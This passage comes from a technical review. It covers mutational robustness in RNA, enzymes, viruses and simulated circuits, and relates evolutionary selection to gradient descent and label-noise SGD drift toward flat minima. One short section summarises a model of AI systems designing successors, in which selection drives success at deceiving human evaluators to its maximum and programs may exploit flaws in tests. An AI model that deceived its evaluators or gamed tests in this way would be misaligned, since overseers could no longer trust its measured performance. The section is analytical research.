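A fair test of these predictions needs competitors of equal fitness. Robustness gives a type an advantage no larger than the mutation rate, so even a small difference in growth rate can hide it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting a threshold and letting everything above it reproduce equally, or by simulating the population and assigning the fitness values themselves.

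### RNA molecules and enzymes with a pass mark

In the RNA simulations by van Nimwegen and colleagues, all molecules that folded into a target shape had exactly equal fitness. They replicated once per unit of time on average, and all other molecules once per 10,000 units. The molecules were 18 letters long and replicated in a simulated flow reactor, a vessel whose outflow keeps the population roughly constant. Each new copy had a fixed probability of containing one wrong letter.

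A sequence of 18 letters has 54 neighbours, because each letter can change to any of three others. Some populations started from a sequence with 24 neutral neighbours, the most of any in the set, and others from a sequence with only 5. With 10,000 molecules and an error probability of 0.1 or 0.5, both kinds of population moved to the predicted average of 15.7 neutral neighbours. Populations that started from the most robust sequence became less robust. At an average of 15.7, 29% of mutants keep the right shape, compared with 22% for a population spread evenly over the set.

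The researchers also varied the population size from 20 to 10,000 and the error probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The average stayed close to the even-spread value of 12.0 whenever fewer than about one mutant arose per generation. The simulations confirm the theory well, but they are more about genotypes than mechanisms, because all the successful molecules fold into the same shape.

Bloom and colleagues made a similar comparison with a real enzyme, a cytochrome P450 that chemically modifies a test substance. Bacteria produced each variant of the enzyme, and a variant passed if an extract of its bacteria made at least 75% as much product in 40 minutes as the parent enzyme did. All passing variants contributed the same amount of DNA to the next generation, so activity above the threshold gave no further advantage. The copying procedure introduced an average of 1.4 mutations per gene each generation.

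The large population consisted of 435 mutants per generation and evolved for 15 generations. Each of the 22 small populations consisted of a single sequence and evolved for 25 generations. In each generation the researchers tested one mutant of that sequence, which replaced its parent only if it passed. This is the blind ant's walk through the neutral set, except that a mutant sometimes differs from its parent by several mutations.

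At the end, 50% of new mutants from the large population passed the test, compared with 39% from the small ones (both ± about 2 percentage points). Enzymes from the large population were also more stable, unfolding only at higher temperatures and urea concentrations. Bloom and colleagues explain the link between the two results with a stability threshold. An enzyme works if its fold is stable enough, and extra stability does not make it work better but lets it survive mutations that weaken the fold.

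Mutants of the starting enzyme passed 48% of the time, so the large population's robustness hardly changed, while the small populations became less robust. The starting enzyme was probably already robust because, before the main experiment, the researchers had evolved it for 16 generations in populations of 174, with about four mutations per gene, and those conditions favour robust variants. The experiment is therefore better evidence that large populations keep their robustness than that they acquire it.

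Enzymes that pass the mark also have equal fitness only if the measurements are exact. If readings are noisy, an enzyme just above the mark may fail, while one well above it nearly always passes. Some direct selection for high activity could therefore remain, and a large population would respond to it more reliably than a small one. Bloom and colleagues found no systematic difference in how much product each enzyme molecule made, but enzymes from the large population accumulated to higher levels in the bacteria, and the test measured total activity. The experiment also had only one large population. The researchers argue that chance matters little at that size, and the share of passing mutants stayed between 45% and 52% throughout.

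### Gene circuits with the same fitness score

Kikuchi (2024), in *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, simulated a case closer to a choice between mechanisms. Each model circuit has 40 genes and 120 links, each of which activates or represses a gene. One gene receives a signal between 0 and 1, and another produces the output. A circuit's fitness is how much its output rises when the signal goes from 0 to 1.

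Circuits with the same score can respond differently when the signal falls again. In a monostable circuit, the output goes back down the way it came up. In a toggle switch, it stays high for a while and then drops, and in a one-way switch it stays high even after the signal has gone. Fitness depends only on the response to the rising signal, so selection does not distinguish between these circuits.

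Kikuchi's method separates robustness from supply bias. Kikuchi first used a Monte Carlo procedure to randomly sample circuits from every level of fitness, with all circuits at a given level equally likely to be chosen. The proportions in this sample show how common each response would be if only the number of genotypes producing it mattered. Kikuchi then evolved populations of 1,000 circuits. In each generation, 500 survived, and each survivor produced one copy with a single link rewired.

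In one version of the simulation, the 500 fittest circuits always survived. Kikuchi ran it 48,000 times for 150 generations. In the other version, chance played a large part in survival, so the population settled into a steady state. Kikuchi ran this version five times, for a million generations each. The comparison used circuits whose fitness fell within the same band, 0.01 wide. In the steady-state version, that difference changes a circuit's survival score by only 0.4%, so the circuits' fitness was very nearly equal.

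One-way switches were the most common type among randomly sampled circuits of the highest fitness, but evolution produced far fewer of them than random sampling did. The deficit was greatest in the steady state, which suggests that the order in which the types first appeared did not cause it. *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* gives a large product of population size, number of genes and mutation rate as the condition for such an effect in gene networks. Kikuchi's populations easily meet this condition, with 500 new mutants per generation.

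To measure robustness, Kikuchi removed each link in turn and called it essential if fitness then fell below 0.5. Monostable circuits had the fewest essential links and toggle switches somewhat more. Some one-way switches had very many, with 109 of the 120 links essential in the most extreme case.

Evolution also appears to have favoured one mechanism among one-way switches. Kikuchi examined 42 evolved switches of this type that had no essential links. In 39 of them, the input gene and the output gene each activated themselves and each other, and the other three had three of these four links. These robust circuits also contained alternative paths that could take over when one of the core links was lost. None of the 20 most fragile circuits in the random sample had all four links. In the most fragile circuit, many genes together seem to keep the output high.

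This comes close to selection between two mechanisms for one behaviour. However, the behaviours are not identical, because the fragile circuits switch on only near the full signal and the robust ones switch on at intermediate levels. Kikuchi also picked the circuits from opposite extremes of two collections, so the counts do not show how common each mechanism was overall.

### Faster or more robust

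Other experiments test survival of the flattest, so their competitors differ in replication speed as well as robustness. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues reported the effect at high mutation rates in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The more robust programs in such experiments usually replicate more slowly.

Codoñer and colleagues tested survival of the flattest in 2006 with viroids, short strands of infectious RNA that live in plants and code for no protein. They compared a fast-replicating species that varied little with a slower, highly variable one. Ultraviolet radiation, which causes mutations, improved the slower species' performance relative to the faster one, as the hypothesis predicts. But two species can differ in many ways besides robustness, including how well they tolerate radiation.

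Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, argue that direct proof of selection for robustness requires at least that the winner dep</br>end on the mutation rate and that researchers measure the average effect of mutations in each competitor. Their own experiment, which met both requirements, used two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus growing in hamster kidney cells. Population A came from a genome assembled in the laboratory from several viral isolates, and population B came from a natural isolate that had since grown in human cells.

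A single clone from each population adapted to the hamster cells for about 100 generations. In each round of growth, about 5,000 infectious particles multiplied to about 5 billion. The two populations' genomes differed at 54 positions before this adaptation and at 53 after it. Population A contained the fastest-growing viruses but also many that grew very poorly, whereas fitness varied less in population B.

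When the two populations competed without treatment, A won. The researchers then repeated the contest with increasing doses of 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. B did better as the dose rose, and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second such chemical, 5-azacytidine, also shifted the outcome towards B. Contests between single clones from each population showed the same trend, which makes it unlikely that a rare beneficial mutation in B was responsible.

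B might have won because it kept the chemical out of its genome or coped better with poisoned cells. Sequencing gave some evidence against the first explanation, because B still had more mutations than A after treatment, although A's mutation frequency had risen by a larger factor. An experiment without chemicals gave stronger evidence. The researchers took 24 lines from each population and repeatedly restarted each line from a single patch of infected cells, so selection could remove few harmful mutations. After about 25 generations, A's lines had lost more fitness. Sanjuán and colleagues estimate that a harmful mutation reduced fitness by 44% on average in A and by 6% in B. The two populations' rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly, so B was more robust mainly because its harmful mutations did less damage.

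These experiments show that robustness can outweigh slower replication. They do not show what happens when fitness is equal, because their competitors replicate at different speeds and selection can therefore favour one over the other even without mutations. At the natural mutation rate, A outcompetes B because it grows faster, so the experiment cannot show how much B's robustness helps there. A closer test would compare B with a fragile virus that replicates at the same speed.

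### Changing the mechanism but not the traits

In most accounts of survival of the flattest, each type has a fixed robustness. Mehra and Hintze (2024), in *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*, simulated organisms in which different mechanisms can produce the same traits with different degrees of robustness. Each organism has 20 genes and 20 yes/no traits. A table of 400 numbers, which can also mutate, determines how strongly each gene pushes each trait towards yes or no. Many combinations of gene values and table entries produce identical traits.

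Fitness depends only on the traits. One set of traits has a fitness of 1, but changing any single trait normally halves it. A second set, differing in ten traits, has a fitness between 0.6 and 0.9, which declines more gradually as traits change. Populations of 100 to 1,000 members, half starting with each set, evolved for up to 10,000 generations. At high mutation rates, the more tolerant set replaced the fitter one, as in earlier models.

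Mehra and Hintze then changed the organisms' mechanisms before the contest. A computer search made small random changes to the genes and the table, and kept only those that left every trait the same. Different searches reduced or increased the number of genes that affect each trait (the study's measure of epistasis, or interaction between genes) or the number of traits that each gene affects (pleiotropy). Populations with fewer interactions kept the fitter traits at higher mutation rates than unaltered populations could, while those with more interactions lost them at lower mutation rates.

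Survival of the flattest is therefore not inevitable even at a high mutation rate, because a fit behaviour can survive if a robust mechanism produces it. The study does not show whether evolution would find that mechanism, since the search supplied it. Organisms with the same traits but different mechanisms also did not compete directly.

The finding is also limited evidence about simplicity, because the study counts a gene as affecting a trait only if switching the gene between its two extreme values flips the trait. A mechanism with few such genes is therefore robust almost by definition. Kikuchi's robust one-way switches had as many links as the fragile ones, and part of their robustness came from spare paths. In both studies, the fragile mechanisms are those in which a change to almost any part alters the behaviour.

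### Neural networks that copy themselves

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, followed a population of 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network has a genotype of 100 bits, which a separate, fixed network translates into a program that defines its design. In every generation, the networks start with random weights and train to recognize handwritten digits and to copy genotypes. A network's accuracy at recognizing digits determines its expected number of offspring, and its mistakes in copying its own genotype are the mutations. Offspring inherit the design but not the trained weights. A mutation is lethal if the resulting program does not run.

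The share of lethal mutations fell during the experiment, while the share of neutral and slightly harmful ones rose. Shvartzman and Ram interpret this as survival of the flattest, but their experiment cannot isolate that cause because average fitness also rose, and the mutation rate fell from between 2 and 7 mutations per copy in the first 15 generations to 0.04 in the last 500. Their definition of fitness also includes the share of offspring whose programs run, so a network with fewer lethal mutations is fitter by definition, other things being equal.

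One mutation in the experiment is more directly relevant to systems that behave identically, because it left the network's program unchanged but reduced copying errors by about 16%. The altered genotype was presumably easier to copy. A genotype with this mutation became fairly common but never took over the population.

### When broken mutants help their parents

The population models in the previous section assume that a broken mutant doesn't affect the rest of the population. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2014), in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, dropped this assumption, and most of their populations evolved to be fragile. Their model places 50-letter RNA molecules on a 512 by 512 grid. A molecule that folds into a particular shape can copy a neighbour if the loose ends of the two molecules bind. Mutants that no other molecule can copy stay on the grid until they decay,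 and can still copy other molecules or interfere with them.

The main simulation had an error rate of 1.5% per letter, at which 53% of copies contain at least one error. Only 6% of the dominant sequence's single mutants were still complete replicators, able both to copy and to be copied, even though such a high error rate should, by the usual argument, strongly favour robustness. This compares with 33% for randomly generated replicators and more than 40% for a typical sequence bred only for fast replication.

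About half of the dominant sequence's single mutants were "helpers", which can copy other molecules but cannot be copied. Molecules move slowly on the grid, so helpers stay near their parent and tend to copy it and its close relatives. When Colizzi and Hogeweg removed the helpers, the population died out. None of the single mutants was a parasite, a molecule that gets copied without copying others. Mutants further from the dominant sequence were often "stallers", which bind to other molecules without copying them and so hold back competing sequences.

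The researchers evolved eight lineages that could survive high mutation rates, of which six were fragile in this way and two were more robust. Fragile lineages won all but one of their contests against robust ones, and the fragile lineage that lost was already close to the highest mutation rate it could survive. The lineages replicated at comparable rates overall, but the researchers did not fix their fitness, which depended on which molecules were nearby.

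This result is consistent with the eigenvector calculation, because the system that produced it breaks one of the calculation's assumptions. The result also depends on molecules staying near their relatives. When Colizzi and Hogeweg mixed the population thoroughly, it quickly went extinct. They point to a similar exception in an earlier simulation of predators and prey, where a predator could eat only prey whose folded shape it recognized. Prey whose mutants kept the same shape were slow to escape, so selection favoured sequences whose shape changed easily under mutation.

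## How far evolutionary models describe gradient training

A training run usually changes a single neural network, whereas the models and experiments so far concern populations. Two papers prove that mutation and selection can still imitate gradient training. In the population models, competition among variants over many generations favoured robust mechanisms, but neither proof involves such competition.

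### Mutations that imitate gradient steps

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, start with one network and add a small random number, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to every parameter. They keep this mutation if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by $\Delta L$, they keep it with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$ and otherwise restore the old parameters. A larger $\beta$ makes selection stricter.

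A network with one parameter is enough to show why this resembles gradient descent. Suppose the loss has slope $g$ and the mutation changes the parameter by $\varepsilon$. If the procedure kept every mutation, the average change would be zero. It does keep all the downhill mutations, but it rejects an uphill one with probability of about $\beta g\varepsilon$. The average change per mutation is therefore

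$$-\beta g\times\tfrac12\sigma^2=-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,g ,$$

where the factor of one half appears because only half the mutations go uphill. This is a gradient descent step with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Individual mutations scatter around the average, which adds Gaussian white noise: random pushes that are independent from one step to the next and, in a larger network, equally strong in all directions.

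The procedure imitates plain gradient descent only if it accepts some changes that raise the loss. If it never does, the average step still points straight downhill, but its length is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ however steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues identify this with clipped gradient descent, a variant that limits the effect of large gradients.

Both results are exact only in the limit of very small mutations. They also assume that the loss depends on the parameters alone, so they link evolution to gradient descent with added noise, not to SGD. The formula for strict selection also divides by the size of the gradient, so it is undefined on the equal-loss set, where the gradient is zero.

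Whitelam and colleagues tested strict selection on two networks that learned a sine wave, one with 90 parameters and one with 7,489. The mutated networks, averaged over many runs, nearly matched the one gradient descent produced. With looser selection ($\beta=1000$), single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still roughly followed it.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, include the sampling of data in the comparison. Their algorithm tries $N$ random changes to a network, measures the loss after each one on a sample of data, and keeps the best. They prove that, as $N$ grows without limit, the best change converges to the step SGD would take on the same sample. The proof requires small steps, a smooth loss and a nonzero gradient. Under these conditions, the loss near the current weights is approximately a tilted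 plane, on which the best step of a given length goes straight downhill.

The number of candidates needed is impractically large. With 100 parameters, fewer than one random direction in $10^{30}$ lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. Kucharavy and colleagues accept this but argue that a candidate need not match a particular SGD step, because different samples of data give very different steps. In a digit-recognition network, steps computed from different samples of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart, while steps from samples of 1,024 images nearly coincided.

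A network of 9,854 parameters, trained with only 20 candidates per step, then passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps. This result shows that the algorithm can learn, but is weak evidence that it learns as SGD does. The changes that improved the network were nearly perpendicular to one another, and a statistical test could not distinguish the angles between them from the angles between random changes.

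### One learner instead of a population

The $N$ candidates in this algorithm compete only on their loss and only for a single step. A candidate's robustness would show in its mutated descendants, but the algorithm discards the competing candidates before any descendants exist. The biological model behind the algorithm also assumes the small-population limit, in which robustness gives no advantage.

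To see what difference a population makes, suppose a system has one parameter, $x$. Every value of $x$ between 0 and 1 gives the same behaviour, and every value outside this interval fails. A single lineage takes small random steps and rejects any that leave the interval. Like the blind ant on a neutral set, it spreads its time evenly across the interval, so it spends 50% of its time in the middle half.

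In a large population, members that step outside die, and copies of randomly chosen survivors replace them. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the population at $x$. Once the density has settled, the loss that random movement causes at each point must equal the gain from copying, which is proportional to the number of members already there:

$$D\,p''(x)+r\,p(x)=0,\qquad p(0)=p(1)=0 .$$

$D$ measures how fast members wander, and $r$ is the rate of replacement. The only solution that is positive throughout the interval and integrates to 1 is $p(x)=\frac{\pi}{2}\sin\pi x$. A fraction $1/\sqrt2$ of the population, or about 71%, is in the middle half. The outermost tenths together hold about 5%, compared with 20% for the single lineage.

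Burdzy, Hołyst and colleagues, in *Configurational transition in a Fleming-Viot-type model and probabilistic interpretation of Laplacian eigenfunctions*, study the same process in two dimensions. They argue, without claiming a rigorous proof, that the distribution of particles settles into the first eigenfunction of the region, the continuous counterpart of the principal eigenvector of a neutral set. *Uniform in time weak convergence for a Fleming-Viot particle system* (2026) also describes the particles as approximating this eigenfunction, given enough time and enough particles.

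If one mechanism occupies the middle half of the interval and another the two outer quarters, the single lineage is equally likely to have either. In the population, the first is more common by 71 to 29, because its members are further from the ends of the interval, beyond which they fail.

The even spread depends on what happens after a failure. Van Nimwegen and colleagues also describe a "myopic ant", which looks at its neighbours and steps only to a working one. In the long run, the time it spends at each genotype is proportional to that genotype's number of neutral neighbours, as *Population size effects in evolutionary dynamics on neutral networks and toy landscapes* also notes. In the earlier example of three genotypes in a row, it spends half its time at the middle one, more than the 41% of a large population found there. So a single lineage can favour robust genotypes if failed attempts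 take no time. On the interval this would hardly matter, since small steps fail only near the ends.

### Why one noisy learner can still prefer wide valleys

A neural network's loss usually rises gradually around a solution. Suppose that it is

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12 h(x)\,y^2 .$$

Every point with $y=0$ is then a perfect solution, and these points form the floor of a valley along the $x$ direction. The curvature $h(x)$ determines how steeply the sides rise, so the valley is wide where $h$ is small.

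If the valley has a finite length, a learner with constant noise of equal strength in all directions eventually divides its time among parameter settings in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$. Whitelam and colleagues give this distribution for their mutation procedure, where $1/\beta$ is the strength of the noise relative to the gradient. Adding up the time over all values of $y$ gives the share at each position along the valley:

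$$p(x)\propto\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\beta h(x)y^2/2}\,dy=\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{\beta h(x)}}\propto h(x)^{-1/2}.$$

If two stretches of the valley are equally long but one has a hundred times the curvature of the other, the learner spends ten times as long in the wider stretch. The noise strength multiplies the integral by the same factor everywhere, so it doesn't affect this ratio. A large network has many directions across the valley, and their factors multiply, so a hundredfold difference in curvature along three of them makes the ratio 1,000 to 1.

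The learner reaches the wide stretch because noise keeps pushing it off the floor. Up on the side, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so the gradient pulls it slightly in that direction. The average of $y^2$ is $1/(\beta h)$, which makes the average pull

$$-\tfrac12 h'(x)\times\frac{1}{\beta h(x)}=-\frac{1}{2\beta}\frac{h'(x)}{h(x)} .$$

Halving the noise halves both this pull and the rate at which random wandering spreads the learner out again, so the final shares stay the same but take twice as long to appear.

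This preference has a different cause from the one in a population. The learner's average loss is $\frac12h\times1/(\beta h)=1/(2\beta)$ in wide and narrow stretches alike, so it performs no better where the valley is wide. It spends more time there because more parameter settings have a low loss. The single lineage on the interval also spread evenly over everything that worked, but it showed no preference because the interval had the same width everywhere.

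A large population can favour wide fitness peaks much more strongly than a single learner does. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives the growth rate of a population on a bell-shaped peak. If two peaks are equally high but one is ten times as wide, and so has a hundredth of the curvature, and a typical mutation is a tenth as large as the narrow peak's width, the formula implies that a population on the wide peak grows 4.6% faster per generation. Its advantage reaches about 90-fold after 100 generations and keeps growing, whereas the single learner's preference stops at 10 to 1.

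The valley also limits Whitelam and colleagues' claim that, averaged over many runs, their procedure is equivalent to noise-free gradient descent. Noise-free gradient descent stops at the valley floor, while the average of many noisy runs drifts towards the wider stretch. The claim therefore holds only while the runs stay close enough together for the gradient to be nearly the same for all of them. The sine-wave tests did not measure slow drift among perfect solutions.

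Kucharavy and colleagues propose, by analogy with mutational robustness, that wide, or flat, solutions recognize patterns through redundant features, so that one can fail without changing the result. They trained networks on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. The network with the flattest solution coped better with corrupted images but was no better at learning the new digits. However, it was also trained on smaller samples and with dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages redundancy directly. The experiment therefore cannot show that flatness itself was responsible for this advantage.

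The 10-to-1 result does not apply directly to SGD, because gradient noise is neither constant nor equally strong in all directions. When the network fits the training data perfectly, the noise and the pull along the valley both vanish. Label noise keeps them from vanishing, but when the network is on the valley floor, this noise pushes it only across the valley, because moving along the floor changes none of the training outputs and so no example's gradient has a component in that direction.

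The direction of the noise can greatly change this ratio. If constant noise has twice the variance across the valley as along it, the pull towards wide stretches doubles relative to the random movement that opposes it. The density is then roughly proportional to $h^{-1}$, and the ratio rises from 10:1 to 100:1.

### Gradient steps are not blind

The usual objection to describing training as evolution is that mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, whereas a gradient step is computed to reduce the loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) considers this objection as part of a broader argument that selection needs neither populations nor reproduction. In Arthur's account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it.

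One of Arthur's examples is a lock with 23 lettered wheels. At one guess per second, spinning all the wheels until they show a chosen phrase would take about $10^{25}$ years. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found in order. Keeping the correct letters shortens the search although there is only one lock and it has no offspring.

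Arthur argues that SGD meets the three conditions. Sampling the data makes the parameters vary, parameters change faster far from an optimum than near it, and a small learning rate keeps successive states similar. Arthur grants that the gradient biases the variation, but sees little harm in including biased searches and compares them to breeding domestic animals. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder chooses among variants that have already arisen, whereas the gradient determines which variant arises.

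The calculation for the one-parameter network is a better answer to the objection. Blind mutations followed by selection produce, on average, the same small step as the gradient, so blindness does not change the direction of improvement. It does affect the noise, and the noise determines which of several equally good solutions the system ends up with. SGD's random pushes come from the errors on individual examples, so unlike blind mutations, they depend on how well the system is doing.

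Some biological mutations are also more likely than others. Bloom and colleagues note that the copying procedure in their enzyme experiment turned A into G more often than into C, which they left out of their analysis. But this bias comes from the chemistry of copying and doesn't disappear when the enzyme works well.

### AI systems that design their successors

AI systems that designed later AI systems would direct variation in another way. Harris models this as a branching tree of programs in which each program proposes successors and no design recurs. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans decide to give its successors. Because the programs compete with each other, the model includes a population, which a single training run lacks.

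The central quantity is the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which a program's descendants multiply each generation. A program can have high fitness and a low lineage exponent if it designs poor successors. Without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise and can even fall to zero.

Harris's theory applies to programs with identical behaviour, although Harris does not discuss them. Suppose programs of types A and B perform equally well and both have a fitness of 1. If 10% of the successors that A designs fail, compared with 2% for B, and the working successors resemble their designers, the lineage exponents are 0.90 and 0.98. By Harris's takeover theorem, B's descendants eventually make up almost the whole population. Skill at designing successors has the same effect here as robustness to copying errors.

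Exact copying weakens this preference. Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness is bounded and every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all exact copies of it. The successors of locked A and locked B programs fail equally often. If the two types start in equal numbers and 1% of successors are locked copies, B ends with about 79% of the population and A keeps the rest indefinitely.

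Harris also considers the case where fitness is the sum of genuine capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. If the two evolve independently and the conditions for convergence hold, selection drives both to their highest reachable values. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, which could remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

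These theorems are about a simplified model, which Harris did not test on real systems. In the model, AI systems do not communicate, merge their code, or adjust their designs in response to what other programs or people do.

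## How training noise moves a network among solutions of equal loss

Once a network fits its training data, it can change its mechanism only if training still moves its parameters. For the usual squared-error loss, that depends on the labels. Write $f_i(\theta)$ for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on training example $i$, and $t_i$ for the desired output. The loss on that example is $\tfrac12(f_i-t_i)^2$, and its gradient is

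$$(f_i-t_i)\,\nabla f_i ,$$

where $\nabla f_i$ lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. At a perfect fit the first factor is zero for every example, so the network stops at whichever solution it reached first. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out that ordinary SGD stays at any perfect fit, even one that does badly on new data.

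Label noise keeps the network moving even at a perfect fit, because a fresh random error $\varepsilon$ in the desired output makes the gradient $-\varepsilon\nabla f_i$, which is zero only on average. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues observe in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) that training with errors of fixed size is equivalent to training on a dataset that contains every input twice, once with a label slightly too high and once with a label slightly too low. No network can fit both copies. The researchers suggest, without proof, that other hard-to-fit data might have the same effect.

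### The direction of the noise

The Hessian of the loss is the table of its second derivatives. The entry for two parameters gives the rate at which the slope along one changes as the other grows. There are always perpendicular directions in which the Hessian reduces to a list of separate curvatures, called its eigenvalues. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the table's diagonal entries. A small trace means that the loss rises slowly in most directions.

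At a perfect fit to $n$ examples with squared error, the Hessian is

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad \operatorname{tr}H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f_i\|^2 .$$

The trace therefore measures how sensitive the training outputs are to small changes in the parameters. If the label errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and each step uses $B$ examples, the covariance of the gradient noise is $\sigma^2H/B$. The noise's variance in any direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, so it is largest in the steepest directions and zero along the valley floor.

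Without label noise, the noise matches the curvature less closely. A common approximation sets the noise covariance equal to twice the loss times the Hessian, so the noise fades as the fit improves. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that this is inaccurate as a full description. They prove the weaker result that, for linear models and some two-layer networks with random inputs, the noise's overall effect on the loss agrees with the approximation to within a constant factor, however many parameters the model has.

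### From fast jitter to slow drift

The valley from the previous section, with loss $L=\tfrac12h(x)y^2$, shows how noise across the floor can produce movement along it. Let $\eta$ be the step size. Each step multiplies $y$ by $1-\eta h$ and adds a random push of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2h/B$. The variance $v$ of $y$ settles where the two effects balance:

$$v=(1-\eta h)^2v+\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2h}{B},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B(2-\eta h)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

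For small steps, the jitter is equally wide everywhere, because steeper sides push the network back harder but the noise there is stronger by the same factor.

As in the previous section, the average pull along the valley is $-\tfrac12h'(x)$ times the average of $y^2$, which is now $v$. The average movement in one step is therefore

$$-\eta\times\tfrac12h'(x)\,v\approx-\eta\times\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,h'(x).$$

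The network moves as if it were descending a second, much gentler loss, $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}h(x)$. When there are many directions across the valley, the trace of the Hessian replaces $h$. A single step that starts on the valley floor has no average effect, and the drift comes from the later steps that bring the network back down.

With $\eta=0.01$, $B=1$, $\sigma=1$ and a curvature near 1, the network reaches the floor within a few hundred steps. Moving one unit along the floor then takes about 40,000 steps if the curvature changes by 1 per unit of distance. Halving the step size raises that to about 160,000, because the drift per step is proportional to $\eta^2$.

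Unlike the constant noise in the previous section, label noise does not spread the network out among solutions of equal loss, so the preference for lower curvature is much sharper. In the limit of small steps, the network moves steadily towards lower curvature and stays where it can reduce curvature no further.

Blanc and colleagues first proved the effect near a given solution, showing that a perfect fit attracts the network only if no nearby perfect fit has a smaller trace. Their analysis covers about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, in which the network moves only about $\eta^{0.4}$. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the proof to the full time scale of $1/\eta^2$ steps and to other kinds of noise. This extension assumes that the floor is smooth and has the same number of curved directions everywhere.

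The drift can reach only solutions connected to the current one by a path of equally low loss. Li and colleagues note that crossing from one basin of the loss to another should take a number of steps that grows like $e^{1/\eta}$, whereas drift within a basin takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. For $\eta=0.01$, these values are about $10^{43}$ and 10,000. If two mechanisms lie in separate basins, label noise with small steps will not move the network between them, just as drift could not move an RNA population between neutral sets that no single mutation connects.

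Damian and colleagues allow larger steps, for which the divisor $2-\eta h$ matters because the jitter widens as $\eta h$ approaches 2. At $\eta h=1$ the drift is twice what the small-step formula gives, and at $\eta h=1.8$ it is ten times as much. Large steps therefore penalize the steepest directions disproportionately. They prove that the network comes near a point where the combined loss has almost no slope, but this point need not be the flattest solution available.

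The result also depends on the noise being proportional to the Hessian. For arbitrary noise, Damian and colleagues find that the quantity the network reduces can change as the network moves, and they construct an example in which SGD without label noise circles forever. So gradient noise does not always lead to a flat solution, or to any fixed solution.

### What a smaller trace does to a mechanism

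The unit from the first section that passes its input through unchanged has two weights, $w$ and $a$, whose product is 1. For an input of 1, the trace is $w^2+a^2$. This is 2 for the balanced unit and 4.25 for its twin with weights 2 and 0.5, so label noise moves the twin towards balance.

Li and colleagues analyse a model that represents each coefficient of a linear function as a difference of two squares, $u^2-v^2$. A coefficient of 1 can come from $1-0$ or from $5-4$, and these two mechanisms produce the same behaviour on every input. When the inputs are all $\pm1$, the trace is proportional to $u^2+v^2$, so $5-4$ contributes nine times as much to it as $1-0$. Li and colleagues prove that, given enough random examples of a function with few nonzero coefficients, label noise almost always leads to the true function without the cancellation.

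Blanc and colleagues studied a two-layer network with any number of units and S-shaped activations, trained on a single example. If the activation is tanh, then at a local minimum of the trace all active units contribute equally to the output and the rest are switched off. Many solutions with unequal contributions would fit the example equally well, but the trace can be reduced further from any of them.

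The drift often changes behaviour outside the training data too. In another experiment, Blanc and colleagues fitted two-layer networks to 12 points on a graph. Five random starts without label noise gave visibly different curves between the points, while ten with label noise gave simple curves that ran mostly straight from one point to the next. These networks were equivalent only on the training data, so the experiment shows that noise can select a function as well as a mechanism.

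### The entropic term

The entropic term gives a more general way to predict where noise leads. Its derivation starts with plain gradient descent on all the data. Imagine a perfectly smooth descent, called gradient flow, that adjusts its direction continuously. Starting at $\theta$ with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, the flow after a time $\eta$ has reached

$$\theta-\eta g+\tfrac12\eta^2Hg+\dots,$$

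where the third term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of gradient descent stops at $\theta-\eta g$. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, asked which other loss has a gradient flow that comes closer to the actual step. Adding $\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$ works, because its gradient is $\frac{\eta}{2}Hg$. Over a time $\eta$, this shifts the flow by $-\frac12\eta^2Hg$ and cancels the unwanted term.

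For $L=\frac12\theta^2$ and $\eta=0.1$, one gradient descent step takes $\theta=1$ to 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow takes it to 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified loss. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the known coefficient $\eta/4$ to calibrate a method for measuring implicit regularization terms from observed training runs.

SGD takes each step on the loss $\ell_{\mathcal B}$ of a random sample $\mathcal B$. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, apply the same correction to each sample and average the results, which gives the entropic loss

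$$F=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell_{\mathcal B}\|^2
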